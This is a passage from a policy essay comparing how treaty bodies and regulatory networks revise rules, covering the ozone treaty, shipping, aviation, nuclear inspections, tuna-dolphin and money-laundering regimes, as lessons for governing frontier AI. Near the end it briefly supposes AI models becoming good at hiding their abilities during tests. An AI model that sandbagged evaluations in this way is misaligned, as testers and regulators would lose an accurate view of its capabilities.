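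It is hard to say whether a central regulator would have been faster, because nobody has tried the same law under one. As a rough comparison, the US Environmental Protection Agency removed three substances from its national list of priority water pollutants in 1981, leaving 126, and added none over the next four decades. The two lists are not equivalent, because American regulators can control pollutants in other ways, but the US example shows that central authority doesn't guarantee quick revision.

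### Electricity rules that became uniform but stayed open

Regulators may no longer need local trials once those trials show which rule works. In *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (2021), Bernardo Rangoni and Jonathan Zeitlin used EU electricity regulation to examine whether learning reduces uncertainty until fixed rules replace experiments, or whether new problems keep regulators experimenting.

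Cross-border electricity trading in Europe has involved both networked and centralized rule-making. When the lines between two countries are congested, somebody has to decide who may use them. In much of Europe, traders used to buy the right to use a line and then buy the power separately, so they often had to guess which direction would be profitable. In November 2006, France, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced market coupling, in which power exchanges calculate prices and cross-border flows together. Germany joined in 2010 and most of northwestern Europe in 2014. The EU made coupling a binding rule in August 2015, nearly nine years after the first three countries started.

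A central regulator with the right answer in 2006 could have saved most of those years. But it might just as easily have imposed separate auctions on everyone, since they were more common at the time.

Zeitlin and Rangoni (2021), in *United in Diversity?*, used interviews and official documents to trace how EU rules for electricity and banking developed. They found that the electricity rules became steadily more uniform and detailed, but national authorities kept some discretion, helped write the rules, and regularly revised them after reviewing how they had worked in different places. The same was true of banking, even though the European Central Bank has had far-reaching authority over euro-area banks since 2014. Zeitlin and Rangoni describe the result as a simplified form of experimentalism, in which everyone follows much the same rule at any one time but the rule stays open to revision.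 They suggest that governments as different as the EU's may accept uniform rules only if those rules can be revised.

The simplified form of experimentalism suits weakest-link risks better than the classic one. Zeitlin and Rangoni say that classic experimentalism requires countries to be independent enough of one another to run local experiments. A common rule for containing AI models during tests, which national institutes could challenge and regularly revise, would be closer to the simplified form.

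The EU also has a strong center that can threaten reluctant members. Zeitlin and Rangoni say the EU's penalty defaults often involve court judgments or Commission decisions. In electricity, the Commission finished a critical inquiry into competition in January 2007 and then pursued antitrust cases against large energy companies. One of them, E.ON, agreed in 2008 to sell its German high-voltage grid, and a major reform of the electricity laws followed in 2009.

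Legislators passed the main packages of electricity law in 1996, 2003, 2009, 2019 and 2024, an average of seven years apart. The last reform, which followed the energy price crisis of 2022, took 14 months from proposal to adoption. This suggests that a crisis can speed up the decision stage considerably, with or without peer review. Zeitlin helped to develop experimentalist theory. He and Rangoni set out to explain how the rules changed, not how long the changes took.

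### Dolphins, tuna and access to the American market

Yellowfin tuna in the eastern tropical Pacific swim with dolphins, so crews catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and surrounding both with a net. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimate of 550,000 dolphin deaths in 1961. Since 2000 the number has been around a thousand a year.

Much of the learning happened before an international regime existed. In 1959 a captain from San Diego seems to have been the first to free dolphins by running his boat in reverse, which pulled the far edge of the net under water. After captains met in 1970 to discuss entanglement, one of them, Harold Medina, fitted a panel of finer mesh to his net. By the end of 1972, 40 to 50% of American tuna boats had a similar panel, and by 1973, 60 to 70% did, although nobody had ordered them to install it. Crews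 had reason to copy the panel because removing dolphins from the nets took a lot of time.

The United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972, put observers on boats, and reviewed captains who killed many dolphins. By 1980, dolphin deaths had fallen to about 20,000 a year, 96% below the peak. The main international agreement came 12 years later, so the regime cannot have caused most of the fall.

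But the United States tightened its rules in 1981, and many American boats switched to foreign flags or fished elsewhere. Foreign fleets grew, and deaths rose to more than 100,000 in 1986. The US government had full authority over its own fleet and had found workable methods and made rules about them, but much of the fishery moved outside that authority.

Congress then used access to the American market to pressure foreign boats. Laws passed in 1984 and 1988 required countries selling tuna in the United States to keep dolphin deaths comparable to those of the American fleet. In April 1990, after an undercover video and a consumer boycott, the three largest American canners stopped buying tuna caught with dolphins. The United States embargoed Mexican tuna in February 1991 and later embargoed tuna from 11 other countries.

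In 1992 the fishing countries signed the La Jolla Agreement, which gave every boat its own limit on dolphin deaths. A boat that reached its limit had to stop setting nets on dolphins, so each captain had a strong incentive to use the best methods. A panel of governments, industry and environmental groups reviewed apparent violations, but the country where the boat was registered decided on any punishment. Deaths fell from about 15,000 in 1992 to under 4,000 in 1993.

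A common rule followed the embargo in less than two years, but making the arrangement legally binding took much longer. The treaty that replaced the La Jolla Agreement entered into force in February 1999, according to *About AIDCP*, a page by the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC), which runs the program.

Accounts differ on what persuaded the governments. Sabel and Zeitlin trace the program to a 1991 trade panel's finding that the American embargo broke international trade rules. Ballance and colleagues emphasize the desire to get back into the American market. Both could have mattered, since the embargo hurt the fishing countries and the finding gave the United States a reason to seek an agreement.

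The penalty also continued after the other countries had cooperated. Some of them expected the United States to allow its "dolphin-safe" label on their tuna, in return for binding commitments, if no dolphins died in the catch. American courts blocked that change, and Mexico took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2008. A penalty default puts less pressure on governments if they doubt that cooperating will end the penalty.

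The regime has also had trouble detecting a possible new problem. Observers on every large boat record dolphin deaths, but this costs so much that, as of 2021, nobody had estimated the size of the dolphin populations since 2006. By 1993 one of the main populations had fallen to 19% of its original level, and it later failed to recover as expected. This may be because the chase itself harms dolphins, for example by separating mothers from their calves. If so, the death counts that everyone agreed to report leave out part of the damage. AI institutes could also miss new problems if they agreed on a set of test scores and spent all their money producing them.

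### Money laundering and the threat of a public list

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is part networked and part centralized, since its members evaluate one another but all work from a single set of recommendations. The recommendations are not legally binding, but FATF publishes a black list and a grey list of countries with serious shortcomings, and banks may treat business with a listed country as riskier.

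According to IFC Review's *When it comes to money laundering Cayman is not the problem*, FATF issued its first 40 recommendations in 1990 and made major revisions in 1996 and 2003. Another major revision followed in 2012, so the gaps were six, seven and nine years. FATF moved much faster after the shock of the September 11 attacks, adopting eight special recommendations against terrorist financing seven weeks later, in October 2001.

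The evaluations take even longer than the revisions. FATF finished its fourth round in October 2024 (U.S. Treasury Department, *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations*, 2024). Earlier rounds lasted ten years on average, and the new one should take six (AMLP Forum, *FATF sets out methodology for the fifth round of mutual evaluations*). FATF has approved the first reports of the new round, and countries now have three years after an evaluation to carry out the most important recommendations (FATF, 2025).

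If a country's controls fail at a random moment between two evaluations, the average wait for the next evaluation falls from five years to three. With another three years for repairs, the time from failure to remedy is about six years. Financial crime changes too, but six years would be far too long for frontier AI.

The lists seem to be better at getting laws passed. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. In her account, banks move money away from listed countries, which puts financial pressure on their governments to act.

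Economists disagree about whether listing does this damage. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, cite earlier studies that found little effect, including one of 38 tax havens and another that used annual data from 126 countries. They argue that annual data can hide a sudden change, and that banks may react during the evaluation, before the list comes out. They therefore compare money flows in short periods around each announcement and also estimate longer changes. They found that grey-listing reduced inflows by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and that countries recovered only 40 to 70% of this loss after leaving the list.

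Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, compared blacklisted countries with statistical combinations of other countries that had followed a similar economic path. Blacklisting contributed to a significant fall in GDP per person in some of the listed countries. Whether governments pass laws may depend less on the true size of the damage than on what they believe it to be, since a finance minister who fears the list has a reason to act even if the damage would be small.

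The revision cycle is complete only when banks follow the new law. Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results do not show that listing reduces money laundering.

The penalty also fell unevenly in the study, with the drop in inflows concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. An AI list that worked the same way would put the most pressure on countries that need foreign investment or access to foreign models, and much less on the United States or China.

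### Peer review without a penalty

The EU's Open Method of Coordination had extensive peer review but no comparable threat. EU governments began coordinating employment policy in 1997 and extended the approach to other fields, such as poverty and research, at a summit in Lisbon in 2000. They agreed on guidelines and indicators, wrote national plans and discussed one another's results. They could criticize a government that ignored the advice, but they could not fine it.

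EU governments readily revised the open method of coordination, their process for comparing national policies. They simplified the employment guidelines in 2003, merged them with the EU's economic guidelines in 2005 and replaced the Lisbon strategy in 2010. Changing national policy was harder. *Facing the Challenge* (2004), a report by an expert group led by former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok, concluded that the method had fallen far short of expectations because little happened when governments did not take the comparisons seriously.

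In its *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010), the Commission reported that the employment rate had risen from 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, against a target of 70% by 2010. Research spending had risen only from 1.82% to 1.9% of GDP, against a target of 3%. These figures are a crude measure of how well peer review worked, because employment depends heavily on the business cycle and research spending depends partly on companies.

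In *Peer review of labour market programmes in the European Union* (2005), Bernard Casey and Michael Gold looked more directly at the meetings. The reviews mostly involved a small circle of officials and experts, and Casey and Gold found little sign that countries had adopted one another's programs. Zeitlin, who edited *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005), was more positive. He argued that the method had changed how governments understood their problems and how ministries worked together, though he also found few cases of direct copying.

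Peer review had weaker effects in employment policy than in the tuna fishery or the fight against terrorist financing, where noncompliance could mean losing customers or investment. The lack of such a penalty may explain the difference, but so may the difficulty of the reforms. A parliament can pass a criminal law in a few months, while raising employment may require changes to taxes, schools and pensions that voters dislike.

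### Which policies governments copy

None of these cases has a matched centralized regime for comparison. Research on policy diffusion also lacks one, but it is less prone to the problem of hand-picked cases because it can follow every government in a group, including those that learned nothing.

Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) studied the Children's Health Insurance Program. Congress created the program in 1997 for children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but too little to afford private insurance. States could decide many of the details, including who was eligible and what families paid.

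Volden paired the states and checked whether the first state in each pair had made its children's health insurance program more like the second's between 1998 and 2001. Ohio copying Texas and Texas copying Ohio count separately, so the 50 states form 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs each year. States were more likely to move towards a program that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. They were also more likely to copy states that resembled them in politics, population or budget.

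This is good evidence that governments can notice success and copy it within a few years. But Congress had set the common goal, paid most of the cost and required states to report on their progress. The states were also not competing over children's health insurance the way countries compete over AI. The study supports local trials within a federation more than it supports a network without a center.

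Frederick Boehmke pointed out in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) that comparing governments in pairs can make them seem to imitate each other when they are only moving in the same direction. If every state is expanding insurance for its own reasons, the later states will seem to copy the earlier ones. One remedy is to leave out pairs whose policies already match, because a state cannot copy a policy it already has.

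Fabrizio Gilardi applied the method to cuts in unemployment benefits in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (2010). He compared pairs of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and distinguished lessons about how the cuts affected unemployment from lessons about how they affected the government's chances at the next election. Right-wing governments responded more to the electoral results, while left-wing governments were more likely to respond to the effects on unemployment.

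Peer review usually covers whether a policy works, but governments may also want to know how it affects their chances of reelection. An institute could publish excellent evidence that an AI testing rule works, and a minister elsewhere might still wait to see whether the government that introduced it gets reelected. Elections are typically several years apart, so waiting could add a long delay that better reports would not shorten.

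In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Daniel Butler, Craig Volden, Adam Dynes and Boris Shor used experiments to study the role of ideology. They showed American city officials descriptions of other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies and offered them the chance to learn more. They varied the descriptions at random, so differences in interest could not simply reflect differences between the cities.

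In the experiments, officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Emphasizing that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance. Officials inclined to support the policy were less interested when the example came from the other party. The experiments measured only requests for more information, an early step towards adoption that commits officials to nothing. Even so, the results suggest that a network could spread a lesson faster by choosing carefully whose example to present. A government that distrusts American AI rules might pay more attention to the same rule in a country it regards as similar to itself.

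In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 to see how the reasons for copying change over time. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, imitated larger cities, competed with their neighbors and responded to pressure from state governments. Imitation was shorter-lived than the other three. A rule can therefore spread quickly at first because a prominent government has adopted it, before anyone knows whether it works. The same may be true of AI laws that pass from one American state to another within a year or two, since legislators have had little time to see the results.

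## Treaty bodies that can change binding rules quickly

Cihon and colleagues' main evidence that central bodies are slow is the time governments took to negotiate new agreements. A central AI body would have to go through that negotiation once. Afterwards, its speed would depend on how quickly it could revise its existing rules, and older treaty bodies provide better evidence about that. The bodies responsible for the ozone layer, shipping, aviation and nuclear inspections have all tried to change their rules after finding them inadequate. Of the revisions described here, the quickest bound every member about two years after the evidence appeared, while the slowest still doesn't bind everyone 29 years after governments agreed on the text.

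### Two ways to change the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments limit the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They can change the limits or deadlines for a chemical already on the treaty's lists through an "adjustment", but they need an "amendment" to add a chemical to the lists.

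The rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* make adjustments easy, and no parliament has to ratify them. A proposal has to reach the parties six months before the meeting that will consider it. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision normally binds every party six months after the UN sends formal notice, and a government that voted against it can escape only by leaving the treaty.

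Amendments follow the procedure of the Vienna Convention, the parent agreement. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 9*, a two-thirds vote only starts the process. Each government then has to ratify the amendment, and it binds only those that do.

The parties have used both procedures at the same meetings, so their speeds can be compared directly. In London on 29 June 1990, they adopted adjustments that took effect a little over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment they adopted the same day took 25 months to enter into force, and then only for the governments that had ratified it. The European Commission's *Considerations on Expedited Procedures for Listing New Ozone-Depleting Substances as Controlled Substances* (2003) reports that it reached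 160 parties in January 2002. By November 2011 it had reached 196, which was every party the treaty then had, according to Ecolex's *Decision IX/1* (2011). The amendment therefore took up to 21 years to achieve the coverage that the adjustments had when they took effect.

The same pattern occurred in Copenhagen in November 1992. The adjustments took ten months to bind every party, according to the dates in the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, while the amendment took 19 months to enter into force and still covered only 144 of 184 parties in February 2003. Adding a chemical requires more of governments than tightening an existing limit, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. But the same governments adopted both changes in the same week, and the chemicals were closely related.

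The Copenhagen adjustments also show how quickly the treaty's parties can turn a scientific finding into a common rule. In late 1991, the treaty's scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. About a year later, the parties moved the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. The new rule became binding on every party about 23 months after the panel reported its finding.

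Developing countries, however, had an extra ten years to comply with most of the treaty's limits, and their deadline for CFCs was 2010. This delay was much of the reason the treaty succeeded in getting a common rule.

### The "light" procedure that disappeared

Under the current text of the ozone treaty, adding a substance has to go through the Vienna Convention, with ratification by each state. De Búrca and colleagues list a "light" amendment procedure for adding substances among the features that make the treaty experimentalist, but the current text has no such procedure.

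The original text came closer to their description. A sentence in the 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* provided that a decision to add a substance would take effect once two-thirds of the voting parties had accepted it. Its meaning was uncertain, because the same paragraph also referred to the Vienna procedure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990) shows that the London Amendment settled the matter by deleting the sentence, which might have become the basis for a light procedure.

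At the same London meeting, the parties recommended a review of the Vienna rules to speed up amendments, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*. In 1999 they resolved to keep looking for faster ways to add substances, and in 2001, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/6*, they asked for examples from other treaties. The amendment rule hasn't changed. Changing the Vienna procedure would require ratification, by three-quarters of the convention's parties unless they agreed otherwise, so the reform would have to go through the process it was meant to replace.

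The delay can begin well before a vote. Governments normally wait for the assessment that the expert panels produce every four years before adding a chemical, and the panels set the assessment's scope long in advance. According to the 2003 report, a substance identified just after the panels set the scope of their 1998 assessment could have waited seven years for a formal evaluation.

In April 1997 the treaty's solvents committee urged the parties to consider the solvent n-propyl bromide urgently. Six years later they had not started to amend the treaty, and producers had built up a large global capacity. According to the report, such delays give manufacturers time to create demand, which leads to political resistance to any later control. Since the 1997 amendment, the parties have amended the treaty only twice, in 1999 and 2016, and neither of those amendments added n-propyl bromide.

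Other environmental treaties avoid much of this by using tacit acceptance, under which an addition binds every member that does not object in time. The 2003 report found eight treaties with such a procedure, usually with a deadline of 90 days or six months. Governments almost always accepted changes they could have refused, with far fewer than one opting out of each change on average. However, the report was arguing for a faster procedure, and its figures leave out proposals that governments dropped because they expected objections.

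### Why both sides claim the ozone treaty

Experimentalists can reasonably cite the way the treaty body learns as support for their view. Its Technical Options Committees bring together regulators and the industries that use the chemicals. De Búrca and colleagues describe how the committees' working groups visit factories, run pilot projects with new substances and look for ways to reduce leaks. If users cannot find a substitute, a committee can recommend more time or an exemption. Nobody at the center could have known in 1987 how an electronics factory would clean circuit boards without CFCs, and it was mostly engineers in the industry who worked it out.

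Supporters of a central body can point out that a meeting of the parties could then turn those discoveries into binding limits, even for governments that had found no substitute of their own and may have voted against the change. None of the networks in the previous section's field studies could do that. If each government had been free to decide when the new solvents were good enough, protection of the ozone layer would have had to wait for the slowest one.

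The treaty also strongly penalizes countries that stay out. Parties may not trade in controlled chemicals with them, and the London Amendment extended this ban to trade in any particular chemical with countries that refuse to accept controls on it. A government could therefore decline to ratify an amendment, but its industries risked losing suppliers and customers.

The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover the agreed extra costs of compliance for developing countries that join. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By then they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The fund directly targets delay by the slowest members in the revision cycle by helping to pay for equipment they may not be able to afford.

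The treaty combines networked discovery with centralized decisions. This is strong evidence that the two can work together, but it only weakly supports either side's claim that its preferred approach accounts for the speed.

### The slow correction of hydrofluorocarbons

The treaty's phase-out of CFCs created a new problem, because many manufacturers replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments knew this by 1997 at the latest, when they included HFCs in the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. But they did not agree to control HFC production and use under the ozone treaty until the Kigali Amendment of October 2016.

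Cihon and colleagues blame the delay on fragmentation. One treaty encouraged the use of a chemical that another was trying to limit, and no one had authority over both treaties to resolve the conflict. This is a fair criticism of a networked regime. A single environmental body with power over both problems might have noticed that its policies conflicted. (The paper dates the amendment to 2015, a year too early.)

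But the delay continued after governments had brought the problem to the right forum. HFCs were not on the treaty's lists, so the parties could not use the quick adjustment procedure. Negotiations took seven years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). In 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year, fast enough to double every five to seven years, so it could double during talks of that length.

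The amendment entered into force in January 2019, and its limits applied to most rich countries from that year. Most developing countries followed in 2024, and the last group will start in 2028. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, more than 25 years after Kyoto, and fell the next year.

The Secretariat had urged every party to ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October 2026. By mid-November, 176 of 198 had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 that hadn't include Algeria, Libya and Sudan. They lose little by waiting for now, because the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment doesn't start until 2033.

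### Treating silence as consent at sea

Shipping treaties had the same ratification problem as the ozone treaty, and governments solved it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for ship safety and pollution. Under its early treaties, an amendment took effect only after a fixed share of a treaty's members, usually two-thirds, had accepted it. According to IMO, this often made a treaty harder to amend than to bring into force. For example, a treaty that took effect with 15 members and grew to 90 would need 60 acceptances for each amendment.

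Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Governments rarely opposed the amendments, but they had little reason to hurry a technical rule about lifeboats or fire doors through parliament. A 1971 amendment on oil tankers' cargo tanks, meant to limit spills, also received too few acceptances. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists it as not in force, and a newer pollution treaty has long since replaced the one it would have amended.

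The 1974 version of the safety treaty, known as SOLAS, made silence count as consent to changes in its technical rules. An amendment to most of the annex now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It then binds every government that didn't object in time.

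IMO's biggest test of this procedure came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments worried that terrorists might use a ship as a weapon or hide a weapon in a container, and the safety treaty contained almost nothing about security. In November 2001 the IMO's assembly called for a review, and on 12 December 2002 a conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code. It requires ships on international voyages and the ports that serve them to assess how they might be attacked, write a security plan and appoint someone to carry it out. The code became binding on 1 July 2004, less than 34 months after the attacks.

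Binding rules did not guarantee secure ports. By the IMO's count, about 86% of ships had the required certificates around the deadline, but only about 69% of port facilities had approved plans. Most of the rest caught up within months. But a certificate shows that somebody has approved a plan, which is little evidence that guards at a port would follow it.

Pressure from the United States also helped. Congress had passed a port security law in November 2002, weeks before the IMO conference finished, with compatible requirements and the same deadline. A shipowner whose government had objected to the code would still have risked delay or refusal at American ports. Governments therefore had a commercial reason to join, as well as an easy way to do so through tacit acceptance.

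The IMO has no such procedure for amending its own charter. Members voted in November 1991 to write the committee that deals with port paperwork into the charter, and the change took effect 17 years later, in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. Another set of amendments, from 1993, took nine years, by the dates in the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. Nobody had a strong reason to block either set. They were slow because a member's silence counted as refusal, whereas it counted as acceptance for the worldwide security code, which the IMO produced in under three years.

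### Aviation standards that governments can decline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), also a UN agency, delegates even more authority to its Council, which can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote. The Council had 36 members in 2015, so 24 governments could adopt one. The standard then becomes effective for all ICAO member states (191 in 2015) unless a majority of them disapproves.

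The other governments accept this partly because they can decline to follow a standard. A state that finds a standard impracticable may file a difference, which is a notice to ICAO of how its own rules depart from the common one. This makes ICAO standards weaker than ozone adjustments but also more informative, since airlines and other regulators can look up which rules each state follows, although many governments neglect to report their differences.

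On 8 March 2014 Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared with 239 people on board. Nobody knew where it had gone down, because airlines were not required to track their aircraft over the open ocean. In November 2015, 20 months later, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic controllers receive position reports less often than that. The standard applied from 8 November 2018, 56 months after the disappearance.

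Most of that time passed after the Council had made its decision. Airlines needed time to install equipment and arrange satellite services, so a faster vote would not have saved much time. In March 2016 the Council also required new large aircraft to transmit their position automatically when in distress. A central body can move a deadline earlier or later for everyone at once, and postponements moved this one from January 2021 to January 2025.

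The record looks worse if we count from June 2009, when Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, because the revision then took more than nine years. Searchers needed almost two years to find the main wreckage. In December 2009, French investigators recommended studying whether to make aircraft transmit their position regularly, but it took a second disaster, the loss of MH370 more than four years later, to get a tracking standard.

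Timing a regime's response from a disaster tends to make the regime look faster than it is. This measures how quickly it acts once the problem has wide attention, and leaves out any earlier years when experts knew about the problem but nobody with authority took it up.

ICAO also checks compliance. Since 1999 it has audited how well each government oversees its airlines and airports, and it publishes results. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the United States restricts airlines from countries whose oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and the European Union bans unsafe carriers from its airspace. As in shipping, the central body writes the rules, and members with large markets impose much of the penalty for breaking them.

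### Nuclear inspections that each state had to accept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq and found nothing seriously wrong. After the war, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at a site the IAEA had been visiting. The prewar inspections had mostly covered declared material at declared sites.

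Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began a reform program in 1993 called "93+2" because they hoped to finish it within two years. By 1995 they had sorted the proposals into those the IAEA already had legal authority to carry out and those that needed new authority. Inspectors could soon use the measures in the first group, which included taking samples at sites they already visited to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

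The second group took longer. The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, almost six years after the discoveries in Iraq. It lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and requires governments to report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. But the board could approve only a model, so each state had to agree to its own version and bring it into force.

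Australia brought its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency into force before the end of 1997. The European Union's members followed in 2004 and the United States in 2009. Iraq, whose secret nuclear program had prompted the reform, brought its protocol into force in 2012. By the mid-2020s, just over 140 states had one in force. Syria never accepted one, and Iran, which had applied its protocol for two periods without ratifying it, stopped in 2021.

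These holdouts are a much bigger problem than the 22 countries missing from the Kigali Amendment. A network that covers three-quarters of the world's states provides little reassurance if the rest include those most likely to hide something. Nuclear weapons are a weakest-link risk, meaning that safety depends on the least compliant state, but the IAEA's members adopted a voluntary procedure to address it.

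### What made some revisions fast

The table compares the intervals. It measures legal force, which may come years before full compliance.

| Revision and starting point | Time to decision | From decision to legal force | Who could stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier end to CFCs, from the 1991 assessment | About 13 months | 10 months, for all parties | Nobody, short of leaving the treaty |
| London Amendment, from the first official discussion of its substances in 1986 | 52 months | 25 months for the first parties, up to 21 years for all | Any state that did not ratify |
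| Kigali Amendment, from the start of negotiations | 7 years | 26 months for the first parties, not yet all | Any state that did not ratify |
| Ship and port security code, from September 11 | 15 months | 19 months | Any state that objected in time |
| Aircraft tracking, from the loss of MH370 | 20 months | 36 months | Any state that filed a difference |
| Additional Protocol, from the 1991 discoveries in Iraq | About 70 months | 7 months for the first state, not yet all | Any state that did not accept it |

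Central bodies can sometimes revise binding rules quickly. Three of the six revisions reached a common legal date, after 23, 34 and 56 months, and in each case governments had delegated authority in advance. The other three needed each state's consent afterwards, and two are still incomplete. Six well-known cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

The subjects differ too, so the procedure may not explain the whole difference. Governments may have been willing to delegate authority over aircraft tracking, but not nuclear inspections, because they expected to disagree less about tracking. Comparisons within a single regime are more convincing. The ozone parties' adjustments took effect sooner than their amendments from the same meeting. IMO members could not bring one set of safety amendments into force under the old rules, but they routinely brought amendments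 into force under tacit acceptance.

All three fast revisions also changed technical provisions rather than the basic treaty. Specialists could draft them, and governments didn't have to reopen questions about membership, money or voting power. Putting detailed rules in an annex makes such revisions much easier, but only if the annex has a quicker amendment procedure than the rest of the treaty. The ozone treaty, for example, lists its chemicals in annexes, but adding to them is still slow.

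Shocks mainly shortened the time governments took to decide. September 11 led them to act on port security within months, and the loss of MH370 led them to act on a recommendation they had already heard. After the discoveries in Iraq, however, governments took almost six years to agree on a text, and ratification has been slow ever since. Public alarm fades faster than most parliaments ratify treaties, so its effect after the decision seems to depend on whether the rule takes effect by default.

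### Which of these advantages need a central body

A network can suffer a shock and write technical annexes as well as a central body can. It can also use default entry into force. Ten governments with no common regulator could agree that any update to their shared AI tests would take effect in each country after six months unless that country objected. They would need a way to settle on each update, such as a vote, and a small staff to count the objections, but no standing body with authority over them.

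That network would still be more centralized than one whose members only share information, because each government would have given up some control over its own rules in advance. The important choice is how much control to give up. Under tacit acceptance, a government can always refuse a rule, so the procedure speeds up governments that are indifferent or disorganized. Governments seldom use their right to object, which suggests that indifference and disorganization cause much of the delay in ordinary regulation. Only an ozone-style adjustment binds a government that opposes the rule.

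Even the rules on CFCs relied on member governments to impose penalties by blocking trade, just as port authorities turn away ships and aviation regulators ban airlines. A network of large markets could similarly shut out AI developers, though its members would still have to agree on a start date.

The fast procedures also depend on institutions and treaties that took years to establish. Governments signed the IMO's founding treaty in 1948, and it took effect ten years later. They agreed on tacit acceptance in 1974 as part of the main safety treaty, which entered into force in 1980. ICAO's authority dates from a 1944 conference. A new AI body is therefore unlikely to match the speed of the port security code in its first few years.

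### How far the precedents resemble frontier AI

CFC production, like frontier AI development, was concentrated. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Rules are easier to agree on and enforce when they apply to a dozen companies instead of a million. But CFC producers could sell substitutes, and stricter rules created a market for them. An AI developer that has to withhold a dangerous model may have nothing to sell in its place. Anyone who obtains a copy of a model can also run it without building a factory.

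Chemicals and ships change slowly. A CFC molecule in 2010 was identical to one in 1987, so a limit written in 1987 still worked in 2010, and a ship may sail for 25 years. Given how quickly AI models improved on ARC-AGI-3, even the 23 months of the Copenhagen adjustments would be a long time. But compliance with AI rules might be quicker, because developers can change a testing procedure without refitting a fleet of aircraft.

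It is also easier to catch a government cheating on the ozone treaty than it would be on an AI treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. Using measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing any country to confess or admit an inspector, and emissions soon fell again. Such measurements have limits. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties were still trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports would suggest. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they agreed only to encourage voluntary data sharing and ask for more analysis. Outsiders may be able to see a large AI data center, but they have no comparable way to measure from a distance what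 the model inside can do.

In this respect, and in the rivalry between the countries involved, frontier AI looks more like nuclear technology. Governments guard both for military and commercial reasons, and inspectors need inside access to learn much about either. Of the three UN agencies' revisions, the nuclear one took the longest to decide and has the most worrying holdouts. Rules for labeling AI-generated images might plausibly follow the path of aircraft tracking, but rules for inspecting the most capable models would probably meet the same kind of resistance as the Additional Protocol.

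An AI body modelled on the ozone treaty would also be slow to address new capabilities. Suppose an AI treaty listed the capabilities that developers must test for and let the body adjust the pass marks by vote. If the list included biological weapons and hacking, the body could tighten those tests within a year. But if testers discovered that models had become good at something unlisted, such as hiding their abilities during a test, governments would have to amend the list and ratify the change one by one. Most revisions to the ozone treaty concerned known substances, whereas the urgent revisions for AI may well concern new capabilities.

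The remedy would be to let the central body itself add capabilities to the list, at least provisionally, and give members a deadline to confirm or reject each addition. That would give the body a lot of power, because nobody can predict what the list might come to include. The ozone treaty once contained a sentence that went some way toward this, for a much more predictable set of chemicals, but the parties deleted it within three years.

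## What the network of AI testing institutes has learned and how fast

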